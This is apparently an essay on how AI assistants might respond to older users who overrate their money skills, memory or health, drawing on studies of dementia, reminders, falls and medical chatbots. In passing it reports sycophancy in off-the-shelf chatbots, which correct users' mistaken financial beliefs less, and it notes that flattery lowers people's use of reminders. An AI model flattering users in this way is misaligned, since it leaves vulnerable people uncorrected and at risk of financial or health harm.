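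People who admit to a problem also give an assistant more information than people who deny one. Li, Wang and Nicholas (2022), in *Management of Financial Assets by Older Adults With and Without Dementia*, estimated that 7.4 million Americans aged 65 and over with dementia or a milder cognitive impairment were managing their household's money in 2018. Among people who managed money, 57% of those with dementia reported difficulty, compared with 15% of those with a milder impairment and 4% of those with neither.

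We can calculate from these figures that about 20% of the older people who managed money had some impairment. The share was about 65% among those who reported difficulty and about 16% among those who reported none. An assistant should therefore take "I'm struggling with the bills" seriously and be only slightly reassured by "I have no trouble with the bills." The 65% may be too high, because relatives answered for about a third of the people with dementia in the survey.

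Overspending has causes besides memory loss. In *Financial Decision Making and Wealth Loss in Older Adults*, Lichtenberg, Flores and Rorai (2023) studied 114 WALLET participants, 67 of whom reported cognitive impairment. Wealth loss was only weakly correlated with reporting an impairment (0.22), and more strongly with poor scores on an interview about a financial decision (0.54) and with regularly helping someone else financially (0.51). In *Predicting Excessive Spending in Older Adults*, Flores and Lichtenberg (2024) studied 150 participants and found that depression predicted overspending even after they adjusted for cognitive status.

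The WALLET samples are small groups of volunteers, mostly women and many African American. These volunteers differ from the wealthy investors in almost every way, so the two studies may differ partly because of who took part.

### Knowledge, confidence and scams

Financial knowledge falls in old age, but confidence changes little. Samanez-Larkin, Mottola and colleagues (2020), in *Does Overconfidence Increase Financial Risk Taking in Older Age?*, studied more than 1,200 people aged 58 to 101 around Chicago. Scores on a financial literacy test, which covered knowledge and skill with numbers, were similar for people in their sixties and seventies, lower for those in their eighties, and lower still for those in their nineties. *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* instead reports a steady fall in financial literacy from the age of 60, but no decline with age in confidence in making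 financial decisions.

The Chicago study found only a small increase in overconfidence with age, though the oldest people should be the most overconfident if knowledge falls and confidence doesn't. The increase disappeared after adjusting for literacy. On average, people's confidence matched their knowledge well, but some were far too confident and others not confident enough. Overconfident people said they were more willing to take financial risks, but overconfidence explained only about 6% of the differences in that willingness, and age explained about 1%.

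Overconfident people in the Chicago study were not consistently more vulnerable to scams. Cognitive decline seems to matter more. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2012) studied 420 people without dementia, whose average age was 83. Researchers tested their thinking and memory each year for about five and a half years, then asked them 12 questions about choosing mutual funds and health plans. To gauge their vulnerability to scams, participants also rated how much they agreed with five statements, including one about feeling that they always had to answer the phone.

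People whose thinking had declined faster made worse decisions and gave answers that suggested they were easier to deceive. Declining one standard deviation faster than average had about the same effect on vulnerability to scams as being five years older, and about the same effect on decision-making as being seven years older. Both links remained when the researchers left out everyone with mild cognitive impairment, so a person can become easier to deceive before a doctor would diagnose anything.

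The study measured vulnerability to scams with a short questionnaire and did not record whether anyone had lost money. The decline came before the questionnaire, which makes it a more plausible cause but does not prove it was one. Still, an assistant that looked out for boastful users would miss many of the people at risk, since a modest, polite person who answers every call may be in more danger than someone who brags about their portfolio.

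### Can chatbots correct financial mistakes?

Chatbots can change people's minds about money, at least for a while. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants rated ten statements from −100 to 100 without knowing that all of them were common misconceptions, such as that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns. The chatbot then argued against the one each participant believed most strongly.

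In the first experiment, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement, such as that cats are better pets than dogs. The change was still there ten days later among those who came back. In the second, the researchers compared a chatbot told to correct the mistake with one told to discuss it neutrally. The correcting chatbot reduced belief by about 49 points compared with an unrelated task, while neutral discussion had no clear effect on average.

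Neutral discussion also left some people more convinced of their mistake. Of those who discussed the misconception with the neutral chatbot, 28% moved at least five points further towards it, compared with about 20% of those who wrote down their own reasons for believing it and 11% of those who did the unrelated task. An assistant that politely explores a user's plan without saying what is wrong with it may therefore do more harm than one that says nothing.

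The third experiment varied how sophisticated the chatbot's arguments were. Arguments at the participant's own level reduced belief by about 54 points. Arguments well below that level had only about half the effect, and participants found them less convincing. Arguments above it worked about as well as matched ones. An assistant that simplifies its explanation because a user is 78 could therefore be less persuasive if that user is a retired accountant.

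These results may be too favourable. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people who exchanged fewer than three relevant messages with the correcting chatbot, but did not apply this rule to the other groups. That left 76% of participants in the correcting group and at least 95% in the others, and those who remained may have been more open to persuasion. The third experiment kept only 44% of people in the matched group, compared with 80% of those who received simpler arguments. All three experiments measured beliefs, not what people did with their money.

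The participants were also 25 to 65 years old and worked full time, and the paper gives no separate results by age. Probably none had dementia. The misconceptions were about how markets work, and someone who accepts that most active funds do worse than the market may still believe that he can pick the exceptions.

It is also unclear how ordinary assistants would compare. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino reports So's view that off-the-shelf chatbots correct people less, partly because of sycophancy. But the experiment's neutral chatbot was told not to change anyone's mind, so it did not fairly test an off-the-shelf product.

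*AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that following advice from AI models would move most people closer to what economic theory recommends, with larger savings buffers, more diversified funds and fewer shares as they age. It also finds that the advice depends on what people ask. An overconfident user who asks only how to buy a particular share may get accurate instructions but no warning that the purchase would use half his savings.

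### Checks on a concrete decision

An assistant can check a plan without judging the person's memory. Lichtenberg and colleagues use a rating scale that starts from a decision the person is facing. It covers the four abilities in Appelbaum and Grisso's test of capacity and whether someone may be influencing the person. A clinician has to administer the scale's 56 items, so an assistant can't reproduce it, but the assistant can ask about the same matters.

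Suppose a 74-year-old man says he has always been good with money and wants help moving $100,000 into a new fund. The assistant could offer to work through the fees with him. If his present fund charges 0.2% a year, the new one charges 1.5% and both earn 5% before fees, he would have about $160,000 after ten years in the old fund and $141,000 in the new one. He may already know this and have a good reason to switch. If not, he can see the mistake from the figures, and the assistant doesn't have to mention his age.

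The assistant should also ask what share of his savings the $100,000 represents, when he might need it and how he would manage if he lost half of it. His answers can reveal a problem even if his arithmetic is perfect.

The assistant can also ask who proposed the investment. "My adviser of 20 years" and "a woman I met online last month" call for different responses, though a familiar adviser can also sell a bad product. If somebody has told the user to hurry or keep the plan secret, the assistant should say plainly that these are common signs of fraud. It should urge him not to send anything until he has talked to someone he trusts, perhaps a trusted contact he has already named. An assistant that can make payments has even more reason to ask before it acts.

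For everyday spending, the assistant can add up a year's income and expenses with the user, as the WALLET study does. A woman with an income of $42,000 who spends $46,200 is overspending by 10%. If part of the difference is $300 a month for her grandson, the assistant can point out that this is $3,600 a year and ask whether she meant to give that much. If she did, the gift is her choice, and she may prefer to cut something else. The assistant can also ask about missed bills and late fees, which people may find easier to admit to than a failing memory.

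Users may tell an assistant things they would hide from a person. Zaino describes research by So and colleagues in which people were less willing to tell a human adviser about frivolous spending than about a medical emergency, because they feared being judged. An older man might therefore tell a chatbot about a bad investment before he tells his daughter.

All of these checks depend on the user giving accurate answers. Someone with dementia may describe her finances as they were five years ago, and a fraudster may have coached a victim on what to say. The assistant should therefore look for evidence beyond what the user says, such as a recent statement or the financial regulator's register of authorised firms.

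## Can older users rely on memory for appointments and medicines?

Many older people keep track of appointments and medicines reliably, partly because they don't depend on memory alone. Suppose a 76-year-old woman tells an assistant about a hospital scan on Thursday and turns down a reminder because "I never forget". She may have an excellent memory, or she may write everything on a kitchen calendar and look at it each morning. If she uses the calendar, she doesn't forget appointments, but she might without it. The assistant can't tell whether she means her memory or her system.

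### Worse in the laboratory, better at home

Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill after dinner. It fails often at every age. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) cites diary studies in which 50% to 70% of everyday memory failures involved forgetting to do something, rather than forgetting a fact or a name.

In a typical laboratory test, people sort words on a screen and must also remember to press a special key when a target appears. Older adults often do worse than young adults, but the gap depends on the target. Ball, Peper and Robison (2024) explain in *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory* that a specific target, such as the word "peach", can bring the intention to mind by itself. A general target, such as "any fruit", requires people to check every word, which becomes harder with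 age. In everyday life, seeing Anna can remind a user to give her the keys, but there is no similar cue for ringing the pharmacy some time this afternoon.

Outside the laboratory, older adults tend to be as good as young adults at remembering planned tasks, or better. Scarampi, Cauvin and colleagues (2024), in *Age- and task-setting-related performance predictions in prospective memory*, gave both age groups tasks to do at set times. The older group remembered fewer in the laboratory but more in daily life. Both groups were overconfident about the daily tasks, the young much more so. The researchers suggest that this leads young people to take fewer precautions. Older people may also use more reminders, but Gilbert and colleagues found little direct evidence of this.

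These results are a reason not to assume that an older user will forget, but an older user who is more reliable than some 25-year-olds can still miss a scan.

### Choosing between memory and a reminder

Gilbert and colleagues describe a computer game that measures how well people choose between memory and reminders. Players drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must drag certain circles to a different side when their turn comes. They can rely on memory for this, or set reminders by moving those circles next to the correct side straight away, as someone might leave a parcel by the front door.

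In one version, players earn ten points for each special circle they remember unaided and between one and nine points if they use reminders. The best choice depends on how accurate each player is with and without them:

break-even points = 10 × accuracy unaided ÷ accuracy with reminders

Suppose someone gets 55% right unaided, earning 10 points for each correct answer, and 100% right with reminders. Both methods give the same average score if a correct answer with a reminder earns 5.5 points. That player therefore scores higher on average by relying on memory when the reminder value is five points, and by using reminders when it is six.

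Whether people set reminders depends on their confidence as well as their ability. In one experiment, less confident participants set more reminders even though confidence was unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.01). Boldt and Gilbert's *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (2019) describes another in which people's confidence in a separate visual task also predicted how many reminders they set. When researchers used easy practice rounds and praise to make participants more confident, the participants relied less on reminders but did not remember any better. An assistant that flatters a user about her memory could have the same effect.

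### How older adults choose

Gilbert and colleagues expected older adults to favour reminders because some earlier studies had found that they had particularly low confidence in their memory. McWilliams and colleagues later found this low confidence too. However, two experiments on reminders gave a different result.

Chiara Scarampi and Sam Gilbert compared people aged 18 to 30 with people aged 65 to 84. Without reminders, the older group did worse, mainly when they had to remember three instructions instead of one. When both groups could set reminders, the older group set only slightly more and still did worse. The older group had also overestimated how well they would do without reminders, while the younger group judged this accurately.

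In *Optimal Cognitive Offloading*, Tsai (2023) gave the points version of the task to 88 younger and older adults. The older adults set more reminders because their memory was worse, but they underestimated how much reminders would help. The younger adults overestimated the benefit and used reminders too often.

Older adults therefore seem underconfident in some tasks and overconfident in others. Dragging circles is also unfamiliar, whereas a woman who has kept her own diary for 50 years has much better evidence about whether she misses appointments.

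Researchers disagree about whether reminders close the memory gap between older and younger adults. Ball and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and displayed the targets they had to remember at the top of the screen as reminders. Without reminders, adults aged 55 and over did worse than students when there were four general targets. With reminders the gap disappeared, probably because the older group looked at them more often. But in *When Reminders Fail to Eliminate Age Differences in Prospective Memory*, older adults were overconfident, checked reminders no more often than young adults, and still did worse. A reminder that people must look up may therefore help less than one that sounds at the right moment.

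### Does correcting confidence help?

Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, asked half of 116 American adults to predict their score before each practice round of a memory task, then told them how far off they were. Untrained participants later underestimated their unaided accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while trained participants were almost exactly right on average. Both groups still used too many reminders, perhaps because remembering takes effort.

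Direct advice worked better in an earlier experiment. When researchers told players whether memory or reminders would probably earn them more points, the excessive use of reminders disappeared. This suggests that an assistant should recommend a reminder for the task at hand without trying to change the user's opinion of her memory. The evidence is indirect, however. Engeler and Gilbert's participants were 37 on average, and people in both experiments used too many reminders, whereas a user who says she "never forgets" may set too few.

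### Five appointments in one day

A user who books five appointments in one day may remember all of them and still miss the last two because they underestimated how long the earlier ones would take. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to this tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when similar tasks have overrun before. In an experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in about five weeks and took about eight.

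It is unclear whether age makes the planning fallacy worse. It could if people slow down but still plan for their old speed, a mistake similar to the one in the step-over test. Long experience with the same errands could instead reduce it. A full day also gives people more to remember, and in Scarampi and Gilbert's experiment the older group fell furthest behind when they had more instructions.

An assistant can check the plan without settling any of this, and the check would be just as useful to someone of 40. Five appointments of 45 minutes take three hours and 45 minutes. Six journeys of 25 minutes, including those from and to home, add two and a half hours. If every appointment runs 15 minutes late, the day lasts seven and a half hours without a lunch break. The assistant can show the user this total and ask which appointment could move.

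### Taking medicines

People's own accounts of taking medicines can be unreliable because someone who forgets a dose may also forget having missed it. McDaniel (2009) also cites research suggesting that older adults are especially likely to confuse doing something with imagining it when they have done both repeatedly. A man who thinks about his morning pill every day may remember taking it today when he only meant to, or may take it twice because he thinks he only imagined the first dose.

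A large trial shows that people's apparent ability to manage their medicines can differ greatly from how they actually take them. *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden, whose average age was about 75. To take part, people had to be able to manage their own medicines. Half received a tablet computer with an app that reminded them about medicines and appointments, and the others had only their usual care. Nurses then counted the remaining pills for two of each person's regular medicines. The table shows the estimated share of people who had taken between 80% and 110% of the prescribed amount of both medicines over 30 days.

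| Time since the start | With the app | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42.2% | 39.5% |
| 12 months | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| 18 months | 47.4% | 38.5% |

At every point, fewer than half of each group met the standard. The standard is strict because a person has to pass on both medicines. If 65% of people took each one properly and the two were unrelated, only 42% would pass. Pill counts also can't show whether someone swallowed a pill or took it at the right time. The trial did not compare the counts with what people said about themselves, so we don't know from it how many overestimated their reliability. Still, the results show that "I manage my own pills" is weak evidence that someone with mild cognitive impairment takes them as prescribed.

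A pill box with a compartment for each day is more reliable than memory, because an empty compartment shows that that day's pill is gone. An assistant can therefore ask the user to check the box instead of asking whether they remember taking the pill.

### Trials of phone and voice reminders

None of the differences between the groups in the table was statistically significant. At 18 months, the app's true effect could have been anything from a two-point fall to a 20-point rise. About 40% of participants had dropped out by then, and the pill counts covered only 296 people. App use was also low. Half of the users the researchers tracked opened the app no more than 125 times in the first year, or about once every three days. The app group scored 0.75 points higher on quality of life, on a scale from 13 to 52, but the researchers' original planned analysis found no significant difference.

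Smaller studies are more encouraging. *Metamemory*, a review, describes a four-week trial in which 52 people with mild cognitive impairment used a reminder app or a digital recorder on their phones and forgot less. It also describes a study of 22 people with Alzheimer's disease, in which those using a phone calendar missed fewer events than those using a paper one. *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors* (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) found that ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia completed more tasks in a laboratory when a phone prompted them. These studies show that prompts can work over a short period, but they don't show whether people will still respond to them a year later.

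Voice prompts avoid some of the difficulty of using a screen. In *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program Delivered via Digital Voice Assistants*, Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 15 of 30 Australians with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia an Alexa device programmed around their own goals. Over 12 weeks, these users responded to a goal at least once a week 70% of the time. This measure is lenient, since someone could ignore six prompts out of seven and still count as responding that week. The part for activities and appointments was the most popular but the only one to miss its target for use. Users rated the system's usability 56 out of 100 on average, which the researchers call marginally acceptable.

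### AI-Care

*AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The assistant, also called AI-Care, is built on top of a website that families use to organise care. Adding an event on the website takes several steps, but with AI-Care the user can say what she wants. If she asks for a doctor's appointment but gives no time, the software asks for one instead of guessing. If her request matches several existing entries, it reads out a numbered list. It answers questions about medicines and allergies only from records that a carer has checked, and it cannot change those records. It also logs every change to the calendar so that a carer can correct mistakes.

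Four women with mild-to-moderate dementia, average age 84, successfully used AI-Care to add an item to a to-do list, put an event on a calendar and check their allergies. They gave the system average scores of 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.5 for competence, and said they would like to have it. The researchers have not yet compared it with the ordinary menus or tested it in daily use. The women were also following instructions to create entries, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work for a user who sees no need for a reminder.

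### What families already do

People with mild cognitive impairment often depend on someone else to make reminders work. Benandi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *The Only Thing Certain About This is Uncertainty*, analysed interviews with six people with the condition and ten of their care partners, mostly spouses. The partners arranged joint doctor's appointments, put notes where the person would see them and set up devices. In one home, an Alexa device reminded a man to take out the rubbish at about eight each evening.

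A man with a recent diagnosis had made a handwritten record of his medicines. People with more advanced impairment were generally less aware of their limits, so they were less likely to set up such a system even though they needed it more. This is a reason to start early, while the user can still choose a method and get used to it.

Many families trusted whiteboards, notebooks and paper calendars more than software, which often made extra work for the older person's partner. One daughter kept a list of her father's medicines in an online document, but her siblings often didn't tell her about changes after a doctor's visit. An assistant that relied on an outdated list could remind him to take the wrong pill. Reminders also had to come at the right time, because a spoken reminder is useless if the person is in the garden.

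All the interviewees came from one support programme, and each had a care partner. Yadav and colleagues cite an estimate that at least a quarter of older adults with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia live alone. Those who do may have nobody to set up the device or notice when it stops working.

### Why a reminder is the easiest case

An assistant can offer an older user a reminder without deciding whether "I never forget" is true. People of all ages benefit from reminders, so offering one implies nothing about the user's age. In one of the experiments that Gilbert and colleagues describe, players forgot about 45% of their instructions unaided and about 5% with reminders. A reminder takes a few seconds to set up, and the user can delete it. If it cuts the chance of missing an appointment from 5% to 1%, and a missed appointment takes two hours to sort out, it saves nearly five minutes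 on average.

Reminders work less well when there are too many of them. Participants in the Alexa trial chose to receive between seven and 52 prompts a week, and someone who hears seven a day may stop listening to the one about her heart medicine. Murphy and Castel (2023) found that older adults tended to use memory aids for information that mattered to them personally, while young adults used them for information worth more points. Older users may therefore be good judges of which reminders are worth having.

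Dependence is another drawback of reminders. As Pepper (2022) notes, reminders take effort to set up and make forgetting more likely if they fail. Ball and colleagues cite research in which people made less effort to learn something when they knew a reminder would be available. A flat battery could then make a user miss an appointment she would once have remembered, so important appointments should also go on paper.

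Some older people refuse reminders because they fear their memory will weaken without practice. Gilbert and colleagues think this fear is overstated, and describe an experiment in which using reminders did not harm people's unaided memory afterwards. But the experiment covered only the short term, so it can't rule out a gradual loss over years. Gilbert and colleagues also report that people tend to stick with whichever method they have used before, so a user who refuses reminders at 70 may still refuse them at 80, when she needs them more.

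If an older user declines a reminder about a scan, the assistant should accept her answer and not set one secretly. If a medicine is dangerous to miss or to take twice, the assistant should ask how she keeps track of it. An answer like "I use a pill box and fill it on Sundays" is much more reassuring than "I never forget".

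## What if an older user overrates their health or strength?

Older users may judge a risk by how they feel, which is a better guide to some risks than to others. One user may ask an assistant how to stop his blood pressure medicine because he feels well. Another may feel strong enough to clear a gutter from a ladder or go on a long hike alone. A third may mention that she has been short of breath since yesterday, then add that it's nothing.

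### Judging a step or a reach

About a third of the over-75s in the step-over test chose a height they could not clear. Sakurai and colleagues also asked the older participants about falls, and found that 20 of the 88 who overestimated themselves (23%) had fallen in the previous year, compared with 52 of the other 406 (13%). This doesn't prove that overestimation causes falls, because the falls came before the test. Weaker legs may explain both the falls and the overestimation, since people who had fallen could not step as high as the others.

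The same person can be overconfident about one movement and too cautious about another. Bauer, Gölz and colleagues (2025), in *Older adults do not consistently overestimate their action opportunities across different settings*, asked 40 people aged 61 to 81 whether they could step sideways over a bar, reach an object or fit a hand through a gap. They said yes too often for the bar and the object but tended to be too cautious about the gap. Younger adults also overestimated their stepping and reaching, but by less. Jain, Schweighofer and Finley (2024), in *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging*, review research in which people's errors on one stepping task did not predict their errors on another.

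An assistant therefore can't tell much from a user's general confidence about how safely they can work on a ladder, but it can still give advice that allows for the likely mistake. People who overestimate their reach may lean too far towards the last stretch of gutter, so the assistant can suggest climbing down and moving the ladder, which is sensible at any age.

### Do people who underrate their risk fall more often?

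In *Determinants of disparities between perceived and physiological risk of falling*, Delbaere, Close and colleagues (2010) followed 500 Australians aged 70 to 90 who lived at home and had no dementia diagnosis. The researchers estimated each person's physical risk of falling from tests of vision, leg strength, reaction time, sway and sense of limb position. A questionnaire measured how concerned people were about falling during everyday activities. The last column of the table shows how many had at least one fall that injured them, or two that did not, over the next year.

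| Measured risk | Concern about falling | People | Average age | Injurious or repeated falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 144 | 76.3 | 20% |
| Low | High | 54 | 77.5 | 39% |
| High | Low | 100 | 77.5 | 34% |
| High | High | 202 | 79.7 | 41% |

The unconcerned people at high risk fell slightly less often than those who knew their risk (34% against 41%). The researchers had expected the opposite and concluded that low concern was protective. That conclusion is shaky, because the gap could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The unconcerned group was also younger and stronger, took fewer medicines and had a slightly lower measured risk, so some of their confidence may have been justified. But they still fell much more often than the unconcerned people whose measured risk was low (34% against 20%).

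The study did not test whether correcting people's views would help. Of the 34 unconcerned people at high risk who fell, only six became more concerned afterwards. Delbaere and colleagues recommend encouraging this group to do demanding balance exercises, which would help them whether or not they came to see themselves as at risk.

Later studies cast doubt on how much worry and misjudgement matter. *The short- and long-term temporal relation between falls and concern about falling* covered older adults who had not fallen in the past year, and found no evidence that concern predicted later falls. Previous falls may explain part of the Australian result, since 40% of the concerned high-risk group had fallen in the year before the study, compared with 15% of the unconcerned high-risk group. Kluft, Bruijn and colleagues (2019), in *Does misjudgement in a stepping down paradigm predict falls*,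 followed 55 older adults for ten months, during which 20 fell. Adding a measure of the gap between perceived and actual ability did not improve the researchers' predictions, but none of their predictions was accurate and the sample was small.

Older people's choices may reveal more about their risk of falling than how cautious they say they are. Jain and colleagues asked older adults which of several planks they would walk across. Those who chose riskier planks fell more over the next 12 months, yet they described themselves as cautious in everyday life. Nobody crossed a plank, so the researchers had to estimate the danger of each choice. Still, an assistant will probably learn more by asking a user how he plans to reach the gutter than by asking whether he is careful.

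### The harm done by fear

People who fear falling may go out less and lose strength and balance, which makes them more likely to fall. *Consistency and test–retest reliability of stepping tests* calls this the danger of underestimating one's ability. In the Australian study, people with a low measured risk fell nearly twice as often if they were worried (39% against 20%). But the worried group exercised as much as the confident one, so inactivity doesn't explain the difference. The worried group had more symptoms of depression. They also did worse on an additional balance test, so some may have noticed unsteadiness that the main tests missed.

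*Test-retest reliability, internal consistency, construct validity and factor structure*, a study of a questionnaire on the risk of falling, reports that a moderate level of perceived risk is considered best because it makes people careful without making them give up activities. If an assistant tells a 74-year-old that long hikes are unwise at her age, she may give up the exercise that keeps her steady.

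The assistant can help make the hike safer instead. Jain and colleagues describe a walker choosing between a long, smooth path and a short one with loose gravel and obstacles. An assistant can point out this kind of choice on a map and ask about the user's longest recent walk with a similar climb and pack. If the user hasn't done one, it can suggest a one-day trial hike first. Anyone hiking alone should leave their route and return time with someone, and carry a way to call for help where phones have no signal.

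### When a user says a symptom is nothing

People's ratings of their own health predict how long they will live. In 1997 Ellen Idler and Yael Benyamini reviewed 27 studies and found that in nearly all of them, people who rated their health worse were more likely to die in the following years, even after researchers adjusted for known illnesses. People may notice changes that aren't in their medical records.

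But feeling healthy in general is poor evidence about a particular danger. A woman who has felt well for years can still suddenly have a heart attack. In the Australian study, unconcerned people at high risk of falling gave their quality of life the same average rating as unconcerned people at low risk (92.9).

Some illnesses are harder to recognise in old age. A heart attack may cause breathlessness, exhaustion or confusion without chest pain. A serious infection may cause little or no fever because the immune response is weaker, and the first sign may be a fall or sudden confusion. Medicines can hide other signs. Beta blockers, for example, slow the heart and can prevent the racing pulse that an infection or bleeding would normally cause. An older person may then blame the remaining symptoms on age or a bad night's sleep.

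An assistant should ask what the symptom is, when it started and whether the user can still do what she could do last week. New breathlessness at rest, chest pain, sudden confusion or weakness on one side calls for emergency help, even if the user thinks it is nothing.

### What happens when people ask chatbots

A chatbot that can give the right answer may still not help the person who asks. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what care was needed. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search.

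When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming a condition. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

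Some errors began with what users told the chatbot. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Other errors came after the chatbot replied. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

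The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants described imaginary illnesses, so they had no reason to play down a symptom they were afraid of. The sample matched the British adult population, but the main results don't show how older participants did.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, some of which included someone playing down the symptoms. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the emergencies. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but struggled when the danger was less obvious, which is worrying for older users with unusual symptoms. DHInsights (2026) reports that it also sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor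 unnecessarily.

The figure for missed emergencies is much less solid than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it comes from only four of the 60 cases. Of the 33 wrong answers, 28 were about two versions of one asthma attack, and a doctor who reviewed answers for the new study disagreed that it needed emergency care. The researchers then gave the same four cases to six other models in different formats:

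| Format | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original test, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answered in ordinary prose | 50% |
| Patient's own style, answered with one letter | 21% |

When the models answered in prose, they usually told the patient to get medical care the same day, and to go to an emergency department if a certain sign appeared. This advice counted as a miss in the scoring. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers depended on information the patient had not yet given, and 37% included a direct question.

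These answers are reasonable if the conversation continues. But a user who has decided that her breathlessness is harmless may remember only the reassuring part, or never check for the sign. An assistant should ask her the deciding question first and wait for the answer. Neither test involved real patients, and the variations Mount Sinai lists include race and gender but not age.

Results from real patients are more encouraging, but limited. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising doctors did not have to stop any conversation under the preset safety rules, but corrected or supplemented up to six of them. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which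 an AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and led them to use health care more appropriately. An older person at home who types an incomplete description into a general chatbot has neither a supervising doctor nor a tool built for the purpose.

### Stopping a medicine because you feel well

High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling well is almost no evidence that a person can stop treating it. They may feel the same with or without the tablets until they have a stroke. How they feel is much better evidence of whether they still need a medicine for pain or sleep.

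Stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous in itself. Suddenly stopping a beta blocker can bring on chest pain or a heart attack in someone with heart disease, and someone who suddenly stops steroid tablets after long treatment may not make enough of their own steroid hormones. These dangers exist at any age, but older people more often have heart disease or other conditions that make them serious.

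Combining medicines is riskier too, because ageing kidneys clear many drugs more slowly and older people tend to take more of them. The Australians in the falls study took about five each, which makes ten pairs that could interact, and a sixth medicine adds five more. If the sixth is ibuprofen from a supermarket and one of the others is a blood thinner, serious bleeding becomes more likely.

But the user may be right that he no longer needs a medicine. Sedatives and some other drugs that act on the brain make falls more likely. In a small New Zealand trial published in 1999, John Campbell and colleagues found that gradually withdrawing such drugs cut falls by about two thirds. An assistant that always answered "keep taking it" would discourage users from asking whether they still need a drug, which is a useful question.

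If an older man wants to stop taking a medicine because he feels well, the assistant should ask which medicine it is, why he takes it and whether anything else has changed. He should normally keep taking it until he has spoken to a pharmacist or the prescriber, but if he may be having a serious reaction, he needs urgent advice. The assistant can help him write to them: "I've felt well for six months and my readings at home are normal. Do I still need this dose?"

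### Facts that matter more than age

A few facts about a person can change the advice on all three requests.

| Fact | Ladder or solo hike | Symptom | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell in the past year | Another fall is more likely | Repeated falls may be a sign of illness | Ask whether a medicine is causing them |
| Takes a blood thinner | A minor fall can cause serious bleeding | A blow to the head needs urgent assessment, even if she feels fine | Stopping can lead to a clot or stroke |
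| Lives alone | Could lie injured for hours | Nobody may notice confusion | Nobody may notice a bad reaction |
| Has someone present | They can steady the ladder and call for help | They can say what has changed | They can watch for side effects |

Age matters partly because it makes some of these facts more likely. In the step-over study, 21% of people aged 75 and over had fallen in the previous year, compared with 12% of those aged 60 to 74. But people of almost the same age can face very different risks. The two Australian groups with low measured risk differed in average age by little more than a year, yet one fell nearly twice as often as the other. An assistant also can't infer from age whether a fall would cause a dangerous bleed or how long the person would wait for help.

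Suppose two men want to clear their gutters. One is 68, has fallen twice since the spring, takes a blood thinner and lives alone. The other is 81, has done the job every autumn without trouble, has not fallen and will have his daughter holding the ladder. An assistant that went by age would warn the 81-year-old, even though the 68-year-old is at greater risk. It should help the 81-year-old set up the ladder safely, and suggest that the 68-year-old pay someone to do the job and ask his doctor about the falls.

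## How do today's assistants treat older users?

Assistants sometimes help older users with a dangerous plan without warning them, and they may also warn people who don't need a warning. Researchers have measured missing warnings far better than unnecessary ones.

### The GrandGuard test

In *GRANDGUARD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI models on requests that could be more dangerous for an older person than a younger one, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. They first collected risks from 1,000 posts on a Reddit forum about elder care, 25 reports of AI harming older people, and six earlier studies of what older people, carers and clinicians thought of AI. They sorted these into 50 types of risk in five groups: mental well-being, money, medicine, privacy, and "toxicity", which covers manipulation and ageist abuse. People who post about elder care are usually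 worried about someone who needs it, so capable older people are probably rarer in this material than among real users.

Three of the researchers then wrote ten requests for each type of risk, 500 in all. A language model wrote 10,000 more based on these examples. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, kept only those that showed the user was older, matched the intended risk and mentioned no precautions, which left 3,249 unsafe requests. The researchers added a safe version of each and 3,906 labelled replies, bringing the total to 10,404 items.

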